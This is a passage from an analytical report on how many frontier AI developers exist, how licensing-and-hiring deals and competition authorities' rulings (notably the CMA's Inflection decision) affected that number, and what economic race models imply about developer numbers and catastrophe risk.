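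User ratings give yet another list. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. Even DeepSeek, in sixth place with 1,424, would win about 39% of its comparisons with Anthropic. xAI is nearly level with the leader in this ranking but was close to a year behind the leader on Epoch's index three months later. This may be partly because ordinary users can't easily tell which model is better at hard technical work.

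### How far behind open-weight models really are

The December count depends partly on whether Moonshot belongs on the list, and estimates of the open-weight lag vary a lot. On Epoch's index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. Raschka puts Kimi's lag at three months, and flagship open-weight releases since 2024 have mostly lagged by two to six months.

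The gap between open and closed models looks wider on tests whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index so that private questions or answers made up 60% of it. This widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one from 3 points to 12, although the models hadn't changed.

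Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune a model for known tests, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. But the new Artificial Analysis tests also covered different subjects, including long scientific tasks on which open-weight models did badly, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole difference. The lag also varies by field. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

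If the private benchmarks are right and open-weight models are eight months or more behind, Moonshot and Amazon drop out of the December count, which falls from five to three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) could easily give the impression that the gap is much smaller. It reported that on 1 September the top four models on the older Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open, with the best open model only three points behind.

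Every benchmark count also leaves out unreleased models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. A company that withholds its best model for six months is further ahead than public rankings show, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Developers independent of a larger firm

None of these counts measures whether a developer is independent. In 2023 most were not fully independent. Vipra and Korinek (2023) observed in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that all the private organisations building the most advanced models had links to large technology companies. Microsoft had stakes in OpenAI and Inflection, Nvidia had invested in Inflection, and Google's parent company had invested in Anthropic.

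A very strict rule would count only developers within six months of the best model that have no other large technology company as an investor. By that rule, there were no independent frontier developers at the end of 2023, because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. In December 2026 there were two, Google and Amazon, which are large technology companies themselves. The rule excluded OpenAI because Microsoft still had a stake in it, Anthropic because Google and Amazon had invested in it, and Moonshot because Alibaba had bought a large stake in it in 2024.

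This test is too strict for most purposes. If a developer loses its independence only when an outsider can dictate its decisions, the December total is between two and five, but most of the contracts that would settle it are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so the owners of that hardware have some hold over them, as shareholders do.

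It is easier to count the developers that are standalone companies rather than divisions of larger ones. At the end of 2023, two of the three developers above 10^25 operations were standalone companies (OpenAI and Inflection). In December 2026, three of the five developers within six months of the best model were standalone companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot).

| Rule | End of 2023 | 2026 | Main thing outsiders don't know |
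|---|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model with 10^25 operations and still trains large models | 3 | 12, mostly from estimates made by mid-2025 | How much compute closed models used |
| Has trained a model with 10^26 operations | 0 | 1 to 3 on published estimates, more likely 5 | How much compute closed models used |
| Public model within six months of the best | 1 | 3 or 4 in June, 5 to 7 in December | How good unreleased models are |
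| Public model within about a year of the best | Several | 9 in June | How good unreleased models are |
| Within six months, with no other large technology company as an investor | 0 | 2 in December | What rights investors have |

The count rose under every rule that has a number for both dates. The rules have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the number of frontier developers hasn't fallen since the deals began. It doesn't establish how many there would have been without the deals.

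### Entries and exits since 2023

The threshold of 10^25 operations is the easiest to use for tracking which developers entered and left, because Epoch's list names developers from 2023 onwards. The ledger below starts at the end of 2023 and removes developers once they stop training large models.

| Line | Developers | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Inflection | | 3 |
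| Left through a licensing-and-hiring deal | Inflection | −1 | 2 |
| Left through an ordinary merger or by giving up | None known | 0 | 2 |
| Startups that crossed the threshold | Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu | +4 | 6 |
| Large firms that crossed the threshold | Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco, Alibaba | +6 | 12 |

Alibaba is the only addition from after mid-2025. Epoch estimates that training its Qwen3-Max, released that September, took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but calls the figure speculative. Amazon is probably a thirteenth developer above the threshold. Its Ergo model uses about 55 billion parameters for each token, so it would have passed the threshold after training on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for its size. Microsoft may belong on the list too.

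Poolside is a borderline case. If the 39-day training run for Laguna M used all of the roughly 10,000 H200 chips Poolside had in late 2025, it took about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Poolside may therefore have been crossing the threshold just as its researchers received their offers from Nvidia. Counting Poolside would add one entry and one exit, leaving the total at 12.

SpaceX's takeover of xAI was an ordinary merger, but it doesn't count as an exit because the combined company still trains large models. The merger made xAI, previously a separate company, part of a much bigger business, although Elon Musk already controlled both.

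Licensing-and-hiring deals account for every known exit in this ledger, but there was only one such exit, or two including Poolside, so the share is a poor guide to how much the deals mattered. By the benchmark count, the deals account for no exits, because OpenAI was the only developer within six months of the best at the end of 2023, and it still is within six months.

A wider count would include every well-funded startup that set out to build its own general-purpose models. All four absorbed labs would then count as exits. Two other companies, Germany's Aleph Alpha and China's 01.AI, clearly gave up without a licensing-and-hiring deal. Aleph Alpha turned in 2024 towards helping customers use AI, and 01.AI stopped pursuing the largest models in early 2025. A merger between Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere wouldn't add another exit, since Aleph Alpha had already given up. The deals would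 account for four of the six exits, or two-thirds. The true share is probably lower, because the news covers deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars but not startups that quietly train smaller models each year.

The youngest startups on the ledger, Mistral and xAI, both date from 2023. So do DeepSeek and Moonshot, which do well on benchmarks. No company founded since then appears in any of these counts, though several have had famous founders and a great deal of money.

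Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at the start that it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. No public benchmark can therefore show how close it is. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has released open-weight models, and Reflection AI, started by former Google DeepMind researchers, also set out to build them. But Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December 2026, so any open-weight model from either company was at least 177 days behind the frontier. These companies could still catch up, and they might already have better models that they haven't released. So far, though, the growth in the number of frontier developers has come from companies that already existed in 2023, many of them very large.

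### The rising cost of training

That pattern suggests that cost also keeps many independent labs from reaching the frontier. Vipra and Korinek made this argument in September 2023, before any of the deals. A developer has to pay for chips, data and researchers before it can sell anything, but once the model exists, answering one more question costs very little. A company with ten times as many customers can spread the same training bill over ten times as many sales, which makes it hard for a small newcomer to match its prices. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the best models tended towards natural monopoly, where one producer can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected much more competition among models behind the frontier.

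At the time they put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. They didn't expect this cost to keep rivals out for long, but thought the cost of larger models would be a serious barrier. Poolside's experience fits this well, since the $2 billion it failed to raise was about 20 times the GPT-4 figure. Epoch estimates that the largest known training run grew from 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in July 2025. That is nearly a fourfold increase each year, and cheaper chips could offset only part of it.

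Some other cost figures look low because they usually cover only the final training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. Vipra and Korinek warned that such estimates leave out earlier trial runs, and a company also has to pay its researchers and serve its customers. Poolside was trying to raise money for a whole cluster, which is closer to the cost of staying competitive from year to year.

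So far, the prediction of a natural monopoly has not come true. GPT-4 led for almost a year, but the 17 different models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. By spring 2025, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) already described "a more and more crowded frontier".

Training costs and the number of developers can rise together. If training a competitive model costs *F* each year, and all the developers together earn *M* after the cost of running their models, then at most *M*/*F* of them can cover their training costs from sales. A rise in *F* reduces that number only if *M* rises more slowly. Revenue has grown greatly since 2023, and investors and rich parent companies have covered losses. The number of developers could fall quickly if that funding stopped or if price competition reduced developers' earnings.

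Following the leaders also costs much less than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored well above GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index with about one sixty-fifth as much training compute, by Epoch's higher estimate for GPT-4.5. The comparison isn't like for like, because GPT-4.5 was 11 months older and didn't work through problems step by step before answering, but the difference in compute is still huge. The lower cost of following helps explain how Chinese labs stay so close with much less money. Epoch reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

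Cost is more convincing than the deals as the main reason so few startups are at the frontier. It explains why some labs kept their teams and still fell behind. Mistral's best model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in late 2024, but Mistral Medium 3 was about eight months behind the best models when it came out in May 2025. Cost also fits the ledger, where most newcomers are large firms. Chinese labs are a partial exception, although most were slightly too far behind to pass the six-month test in June 2026.

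The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the cost of training is one reason labs accept these deals, and the deals may in turn make it harder for others to enter. Vipra and Korinek listed skilled researchers among the scarce resources in this market and expected newcomers to have to hire them from the leaders. When Google took about 30 researchers from Character.AI, those researchers became more expensive for the next startup to recruit. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

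Compute may become the tighter limit on the number of frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. In principle, a new lab with enough money could therefore still rent chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If that continues, more startups will have trouble finding a cluster even after raising the money for one.

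## What competition authorities found about lost competition

Competition authorities can order companies to hand over internal documents to check whether a large company was worried about a startup before it hired the startup's team. Of the four deals in which a company hired the research team of a general-purpose model developer, only Microsoft's with Inflection seems to have led to a full published decision, which the CMA issued in September 2024. The CMA decided that the hiring was a merger but cleared it because Inflection had few users and put little pressure on its rivals.

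### Why hiring a team counted as a merger

British merger law covers business takeovers but not the purchase of "bare assets", such as equipment or staff that any company could find on the open market. Microsoft argued that it had only hired people and bought a licence. It would have hired individual employees regardless of how many others accepted, and some stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence so that its new employees could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi, and could license its technology to anyone.

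The CMA disagreed, because Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring the same number of AI engineers one at a time. It had hired a team with shared projects and ways of working, and the team continued developing consumer AI much as it had planned to at Inflection. The job offers were also less separate from the rest of the deal than Microsoft suggested, since they depended on Inflection first agreeing to waive any legal claims over the hiring.

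Microsoft also gained access to compute clusters, apparently Inflection's own. The CMA withheld the details and didn't need this fact to find a merger, but it matters for competition at the frontier because Inflection's chance of training another competitive model depended largely on those chips. In August 2024, what remained of Inflection announced limits on free use of its chatbot, Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips.

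A merger must also meet one of two tests before the CMA can review it. Either the target has enough turnover in Britain, which Inflection did not, or the merging businesses together supply at least 25% of some product and the merger increases their share. The CMA measured shares by British visits to 14 chatbot websites in February 2024. ChatGPT had 60% to 70% of the visits, while Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had no more than 5% each. The deal passed the second test only because the CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, since Copilot and Pi together had at most 10%.

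### How the CMA measured Inflection's strength

This was a first-stage investigation, in which the CMA decides whether a deal has a "realistic prospect" of substantially reducing competition. That is a fairly low threshold for opening a longer inquiry, and the CMA concluded that the deal didn't meet it.

Pi came tenth of the 14 chatbots by visits, well behind the ninth. Its share barely changed between January and April 2024, while many of its rivals grew. These figures left out mobile apps, and Microsoft had chosen which chatbots to include, so the CMA treated them as a rough guide and looked for other evidence.

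In its internal documents, Microsoft regularly tracked several other chatbot makers but rarely mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. Many rival developers knew little about Inflection, and the CMA judged from their answers that it was a "peripheral competitor". Inflection had hoped that Pi would stand out for its emotional intelligence, or its ability to pick up on people's feelings and reply in a natural, supportive way. But nobody had an objective way to measure this, and many rivals said that other chatbots could do it as well.

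In its inquiry into foundation models, the CMA considered only Inflection's plan to sell businesses access to its models, which had hardly begun. One potential customer said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, and another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. The CMA accepted that Pi's general intelligence and accuracy were broadly comparable to those of many competitors, but this did not make Inflection an important competitor, because customers could get the same abilities from better-known companies.

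In a few internal documents from late 2022 to mid-2023, a company whose name the CMA withheld described Inflection as a potential competitor in AGI. In later documents, it tended to stress how different the two companies were or to discuss cloud arrangements, so its concern about Inflection as a future rival seems to have faded.

The CMA didn't decide whether Inflection would have run out of money. Nobody suggested an alternative counterfactual, so it assessed the deal against the competition that existed beforehand. It did find "compelling evidence of the challenges" of realising Inflection's ambitions in practice. Microsoft, which had an interest in making Inflection look weak, argued that subscriptions to Pi were unlikely to pay for developing new models. Almost everything about Inflection's finances and plans is blacked out in the published decision, so outsiders have little means of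 checking the CMA's assessment.

### Germany, the European Union and the United States

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2024), also considered more than the legal form of the Inflection deal, and called the hiring and the licence a "de facto takeover" that fell under German merger control. The authority had until recently thought it couldn't deal with such hiring under merger law, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025).

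Germany's competition authority never assessed Inflection's strength. It declined to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection because the startup lacked "substantial domestic operations" in Germany, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FCO Finds That Microsoft’s Hiring of Key Inflection Employees* (2024). Only a startup's current activities in the country count towards that test, but a commentary on LexBlog describes a proposal to include possible future ones. The change would matter for AI labs, which can be close to the frontier long before they have many German customers. The European Commission didn't examine the deal's effects either. It announced that it would not review the hiring under EU merger rules, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024).

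No authority appears to have published findings on Amazon's deal with Adept or Google's with Character.AI. American officials reportedly asked questions about both, but those inquiries are not evidence that either deal did harm. By March 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission had announced a broader investigation into deals of this kind, as Siegel Singh noted.

The most prominent American case is Nvidia's $17 billion deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running trained models. Under the deal, announced in December 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The Justice Department soon began investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny and has sent the company a formal request for information, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Reuters' *DOJ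 probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The inquiry was still open in September 2026. It could end in a fine, but the department is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers.

The Justice Department may struggle to prove its case. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that antitrust law generally looks at whether control of a company has changed hands, and that a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Even if the department wins, a fine for avoiding review wouldn't establish that Groq had been an important competitor. Groq was also not a frontier developer, so its loss as a competitor would affect the number of frontier developers only indirectly, if its chips would otherwise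 have given AI labs a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's.

### The concentration index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration in merger cases with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage market share and add the results. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000.

If a firm with 25% of a market takes over one with 1%, their combined contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, rises from 625 + 1 = 626 points to 26² = 676, an increase of 50. In general, joining shares of *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A firm with 25% could therefore take over any rival with up to 2% of the market without raising the index by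 more than 100 points.

The CMA didn't rest its decision on this index, but its figures show how much the result can depend on whether Microsoft and OpenAI count as one firm. ChatGPT's share alone puts the index for British chatbot visits above 3,600. If Microsoft and OpenAI together had 65%, adding a chatbot with 0.8% would raise the index by 104 points, enough for the American presumption. If only Copilot's share counted as Microsoft's, the increase would be at most 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 points, even with the highest share Pi might have had.

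The index also depends on current sales or use, which makes it a poor measure of a lab's future. Adept never released a product to the public, so its market share was zero and Amazon's deal could not have changed the index. A similar deal with a lab that was about to overtake all its competitors but hadn't launched anything would not change the index either.

### The argument that the deals co-opt future rivals

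Kazimirov argues that authorities should look at such startups much earlier, because their economic value lies in what they might invent. A dominant company may invest in some possible rivals and absorb others. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and its hiring of Inflection's team could both be part of such a strategy, which an authority will miss if it looks at each deal alone.

Kazimirov sees the end of model-building at Inflection, Adept and Character.AI as a clearer sign of harm to innovation than the price or the licence, unless a team's work for the hiring firm makes up for the loss. Checking whether it does means comparing what the team built at its new employer with what the startup would have built on its own, which Kazimirov concedes can't be done with any confidence. Character.AI's model might have overtaken Google's Gemini, or Adept might never have matched Amazon's Nova. Documents showing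 a plan to remove a rival would help, but Kazimirov expects few, because large companies have learned to watch what their employees write.

The government would have serious difficulty challenging such a deal in an American court, where it would have to define a market and show that the deal caused a reasonable probability of harm to competition in it. One precedent would help. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that nobody could reconstruct how Netscape's web browser would have developed if Microsoft had not tried to exclude it, and asked instead whether Netscape had reasonably looked like a threat at the time. Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, had written a memo about the danger the internet posed to the company. The CMA found nothing comparable about Inflection in Microsoft's files, which weakens the case against that deal in particular.

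Kazimirov ranks Google's deal as the most likely of the three to have harmed competition, followed by Microsoft's and then Amazon's. Google already competed with Character.AI and paid what Kazimirov considers a modest premium. Amazon ranks last partly because Kazimirov mistakenly believes it had not released a foundation model before it hired Adept's team. Amazon had released its Titan models in 2023, so the gap between Google and Amazon is probably smaller than the ranking implies. The order would change if the concern were the loss of a frontier developer, because Inflection, the startup in Microsoft's deal, was the closest of the three startups to the leading general-purpose models.

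Courts can't sensibly order engineers back to their old jobs. Kazimirov therefore proposes that a company that absorbs one AI developer should have to give up some of its influence over others. Microsoft, for example, might have had to reduce its influence over OpenAI in return for hiring Inflection's team. That could make a remaining lab more independent, though it wouldn't replace the lost one.

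### Evidence from drugs and inventors

Studies of other industries show that companies sometimes buy future rivals to stop them. The best-known is *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), in which Cunningham, Ederer and Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Projects bought by companies that already had a drug treating the same disease in the same way were about 23% less likely to continue in development than projects bought by companies without one. From this difference, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Acquisitions of overlapping projects were unusually common just below the size at which companies had to report a deal to the American authorities.

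This supports Kazimirov's suspicion that small, unreviewed deals deserve attention, but it also implies that more than nine in ten of the acquisitions had some other purpose. AI labs also differ from drug projects because their researchers take their knowledge with them and can use it again, as the four hired teams did. With a shelved drug, patents can stop anyone else from developing it.

A company could gain by keeping researchers away from its rivals. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which two competing firms can each hire a startup's team. One firm may hire the team, even if the team would be more productive elsewhere, because otherwise the other firm might get it. The paper calls this "talent hoarding". The model shows that such hiring can make business sense, but it does not estimate how often it happens.

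In *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (2023), Akcigit and Goldschlag looked for a related pattern among more than 760,000 American inventors, comparing those who moved to large, established firms with those who moved to young ones. The inventors at established firms earned 12.6% more afterwards, but their innovative output fell by 6% to 11% relative to the others. This could happen if established firms sometimes paid inventors partly to keep their ideas from competitors. It could also happen because large firms are slow, or because they attract people who want a quieter job. Inventions are also an awkward measure of AI research, since labs keep much of their best work secret.

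Even if the same percentages held for AI, they would be too small to support many conclusions. A researcher who is 10% less inventive at Google but has many times more chips may well do more to advance AI than before. Where the team works affects the number of frontier developers more than how inventive its members are, because thirty researchers who join Google can't also keep Character.AI's models competitive.

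### What clearance means for the frontier

The CMA cleared the Inflection deal largely because customers had many other chatbots and models to choose from. The clearance doesn't show that the number of independent frontier developers stayed the same. Customers may hardly notice the loss of a developer near the frontier, but it could still affect how the remaining developers race or who controls the technology.

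The CMA's findings are still useful evidence about Inflection's prospects. A lab whose chatbot isn't gaining users, and whose plans to sell to businesses have hardly begun, will have trouble paying for ever larger training runs. This makes the earlier guess of a one-in-four chance that Inflection would have been an independent frontier developer in late 2026 seem slightly too high. The chance still isn't close to zero, because investors have put large sums into AI labs with no product.

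The CMA's own table shows that a chatbot's small market share can be a poor guide to its developer's future. In February 2024, Anthropic's Claude had no more than 5% of British chatbot visits, which put it in the same broad range as Pi and behind Character.AI. By late 2026, Anthropic had the best public model. The CMA did have reasons to treat Claude and Pi differently, since Claude was gaining visits in early 2024 and Pi was not.

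Authorities also risk clearing a series of deals because each lab would probably have failed, even though the labs' small chances of survival, taken together, add up to the loss of a frontier developer. The 2023 US guidelines allow the authorities to examine a series of acquisitions by one company, but Inflection, Adept and Character.AI lost their teams to three different companies. The CMA's decision on Inflection doesn't address the combined effect of the three deals.

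## What mathematical models say about races with fewer developers

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to study whether the remaining developers would take more care over safety if one disappeared, whereas competition authorities ask whether customers would lose out. In most of these models, a race with fewer developers is less dangerous, but in one, two rivals can be more dangerous than three. The results differ mainly because the modellers make different assumptions about how much one lab's haste adds to the total danger.

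All the models assume that caution can cost a developer ground to its rivals, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns.

### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing, from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

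When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, cutting safety slightly makes a team a little more likely to win, by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. Each extra team therefore lowers the expected harm from a team's own cut. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three, 75% for four and 80% for five.

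Nobody knows what μ is for AI, so these percentages mean little on their own. Comparing them is more useful. Going from three teams to two lowers the risk by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 points for going from five to four.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it took any more care than that, the second team would gain by dropping precautions and overtaking it. Extra teams still raise the danger in this version, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

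Adding teams can reduce the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, but if capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does, a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought the best way to apply their findings on the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. They expected splitting teams up to help only in very specific situations.

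### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the 2013 model, a team that leaves the race takes its capability with it, whereas in a licensing-and-hiring deal the researchers keep working for another company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to such a deal by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms in the industry. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

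When more firms share the same pool, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, below which firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused. As Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

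The critical size also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. In a market below the critical size they also make it safer, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed, but in a larger market they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

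This result is the most favourable to the deals, which often move a team from a poor company to a rich one. But it only applies below the critical size, and it is hard to know whether the AI industry is below it. Whether a company can expect to gain from AGI depends on the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe, and estimates of both differ by very large factors.

### When a lab would accept a month's delay

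Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of an extra competitor. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. If there is no catastrophe, every lab has a business worth *B* at the end, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and every lab's business.

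In Gan's model, whether one of *N* evenly matched labs would accept another month of delay depends on two disadvantages for the lab and one benefit.

The simpler drawback of waiting is that money is worth less if it arrives later. Waiting a month reduces the value of the lab's potential gain by a fraction *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25%.

Waiting also worsens the lab's odds of winning the prize. The parameter κ measures how sensitive those odds are to timing. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. With *N* level labs, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces that chance by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². The lab's expected prize money therefore falls by about κ(*N* − 1)Π/*N*². Before the delay the lab could expect Π/*N* + *B*, so it loses about κ(*N* − 1)Π/(*N*(Π + *NB*)) of that amount.

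The benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, because safety research has an extra month to progress. Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard, *H*, which is the monthly hazard of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. *V* is the amount by which *H* would fall if every lab took a month longer. In the main version of the model, each of the *N* labs creates 1/*N* of the hazard, so a lab that waits alone reduces *H* by only *V*/*N*.

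The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*)

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. If a common rule delayed every lab at once, the hurdle would be only *r*, because the delay would reduce the hazard from every lab without changing any lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab with no rivals (*N* = 1) also has a hurdle of *r*.

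The table gives the results when the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of a lab's business (Π = 3*B*).

| Number of labs | One lab's cost of waiting a month | Hurdle (cost × number of labs) | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 2.66% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 2.50% | 12.5% | 95% | 81% |

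When three labs race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, compared with 69 months and 6% under a common rule. Adding the first rival causes by far the largest increase in risk.

Going from five labs to four changes nothing in this model. Gan fixes safety work at 5% of compute, so a lab can put at most 95% into capability research. Four labs already reach that limit, so a fifth would make them want to go faster without letting them do so.

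Gan presents these figures as illustrations. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research, so the row for three labs is an input and the other rows follow from it. If the danger is lower, so that three labs racing at the same speed have a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces the chance to 3.8%, which is still a big improvement, though there is much less to gain.

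### Does closing one lab make the others more dangerous?

In the table, what one lab loses by waiting hardly changes with the number of labs, and is exactly the same for two labs as for five. The hurdle rises mostly because of the multiplication by *N*, which comes from the assumption that each lab creates one *N*th of the hazard.

Gan makes this assumption to isolate how the number of labs affects their incentives, by keeping the total hazard at any given speed the same however many labs there are. The assumption isn't meant to describe the physical danger. Taken literally, it implies that closing one of three labs would make training runs at the other two 50% more dangerous, and that this would make those two labs more careful, but it's hard to see why that would happen.

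Gan also considers a case where each lab creates a fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of the three-lab total. The hurdle then becomes 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *NB*), which is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so three labs race hardest, though the differences are small.

The total risk still rises with each additional lab from one to five, because something can go wrong in more places. Labs would race at the same speed whether there were two or five, but five would create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. Judging by the hazards Gan reports for other speeds, the chance of catastrophe with two labs would be 51% to 60%, close to the 53% in the main version.

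The two versions give fairly similar estimates of the benefit of going from three labs to two, but for different reasons. In the main version, the remaining labs become much more cautious. In the alternative, they slow down only a little, and most of the benefit comes from having one fewer dangerous project. The second explanation seems more realistic, but it gives less support to the idea that licensing-and-hiring deals reduce risk. When a hiring firm puts an absorbed lab's researchers to work on its own models, the dangerous project may continue there.

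### Safety audits and speed

Gan's hurdle doesn't depend on how much safety work the labs do. Audits that make every lab do more can lower the risk, but they don't reduce what a lab gains by arriving early. Gan therefore concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, won't slow the race.

In the model, if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, three racing labs would put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same amount of safety work would reduce it to 4%. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall to 66% instead of the 63% expected at an unchanged speed.

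Audits are a poor substitute for an agreement on pace, at least if labs respond to incentives as they do in the model. They would still be worthwhile, because a reduction of 21 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe would be a very good result.

One careful lab doesn't reduce the risk much either. When one of Gan's three labs slows almost to a stop, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm can get its rivals to slow down by convincingly committing to caution. Rivals slow down in both models, but judging by Gan's numbers, their response could be too weak to rely on.

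In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace only if they follow a common rule or all publish their capability findings immediately, which prevents any of them from getting ahead. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this because they usually come late and leave out much of the underlying research.

### Why two rivals could be the worst number

A year earlier, Polborn, one of the economists behind the fixed-pool model, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each of *N* players decides how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps the player win a contest, but if any player exceeds an unknown safe limit, a catastrophe hits everyone.

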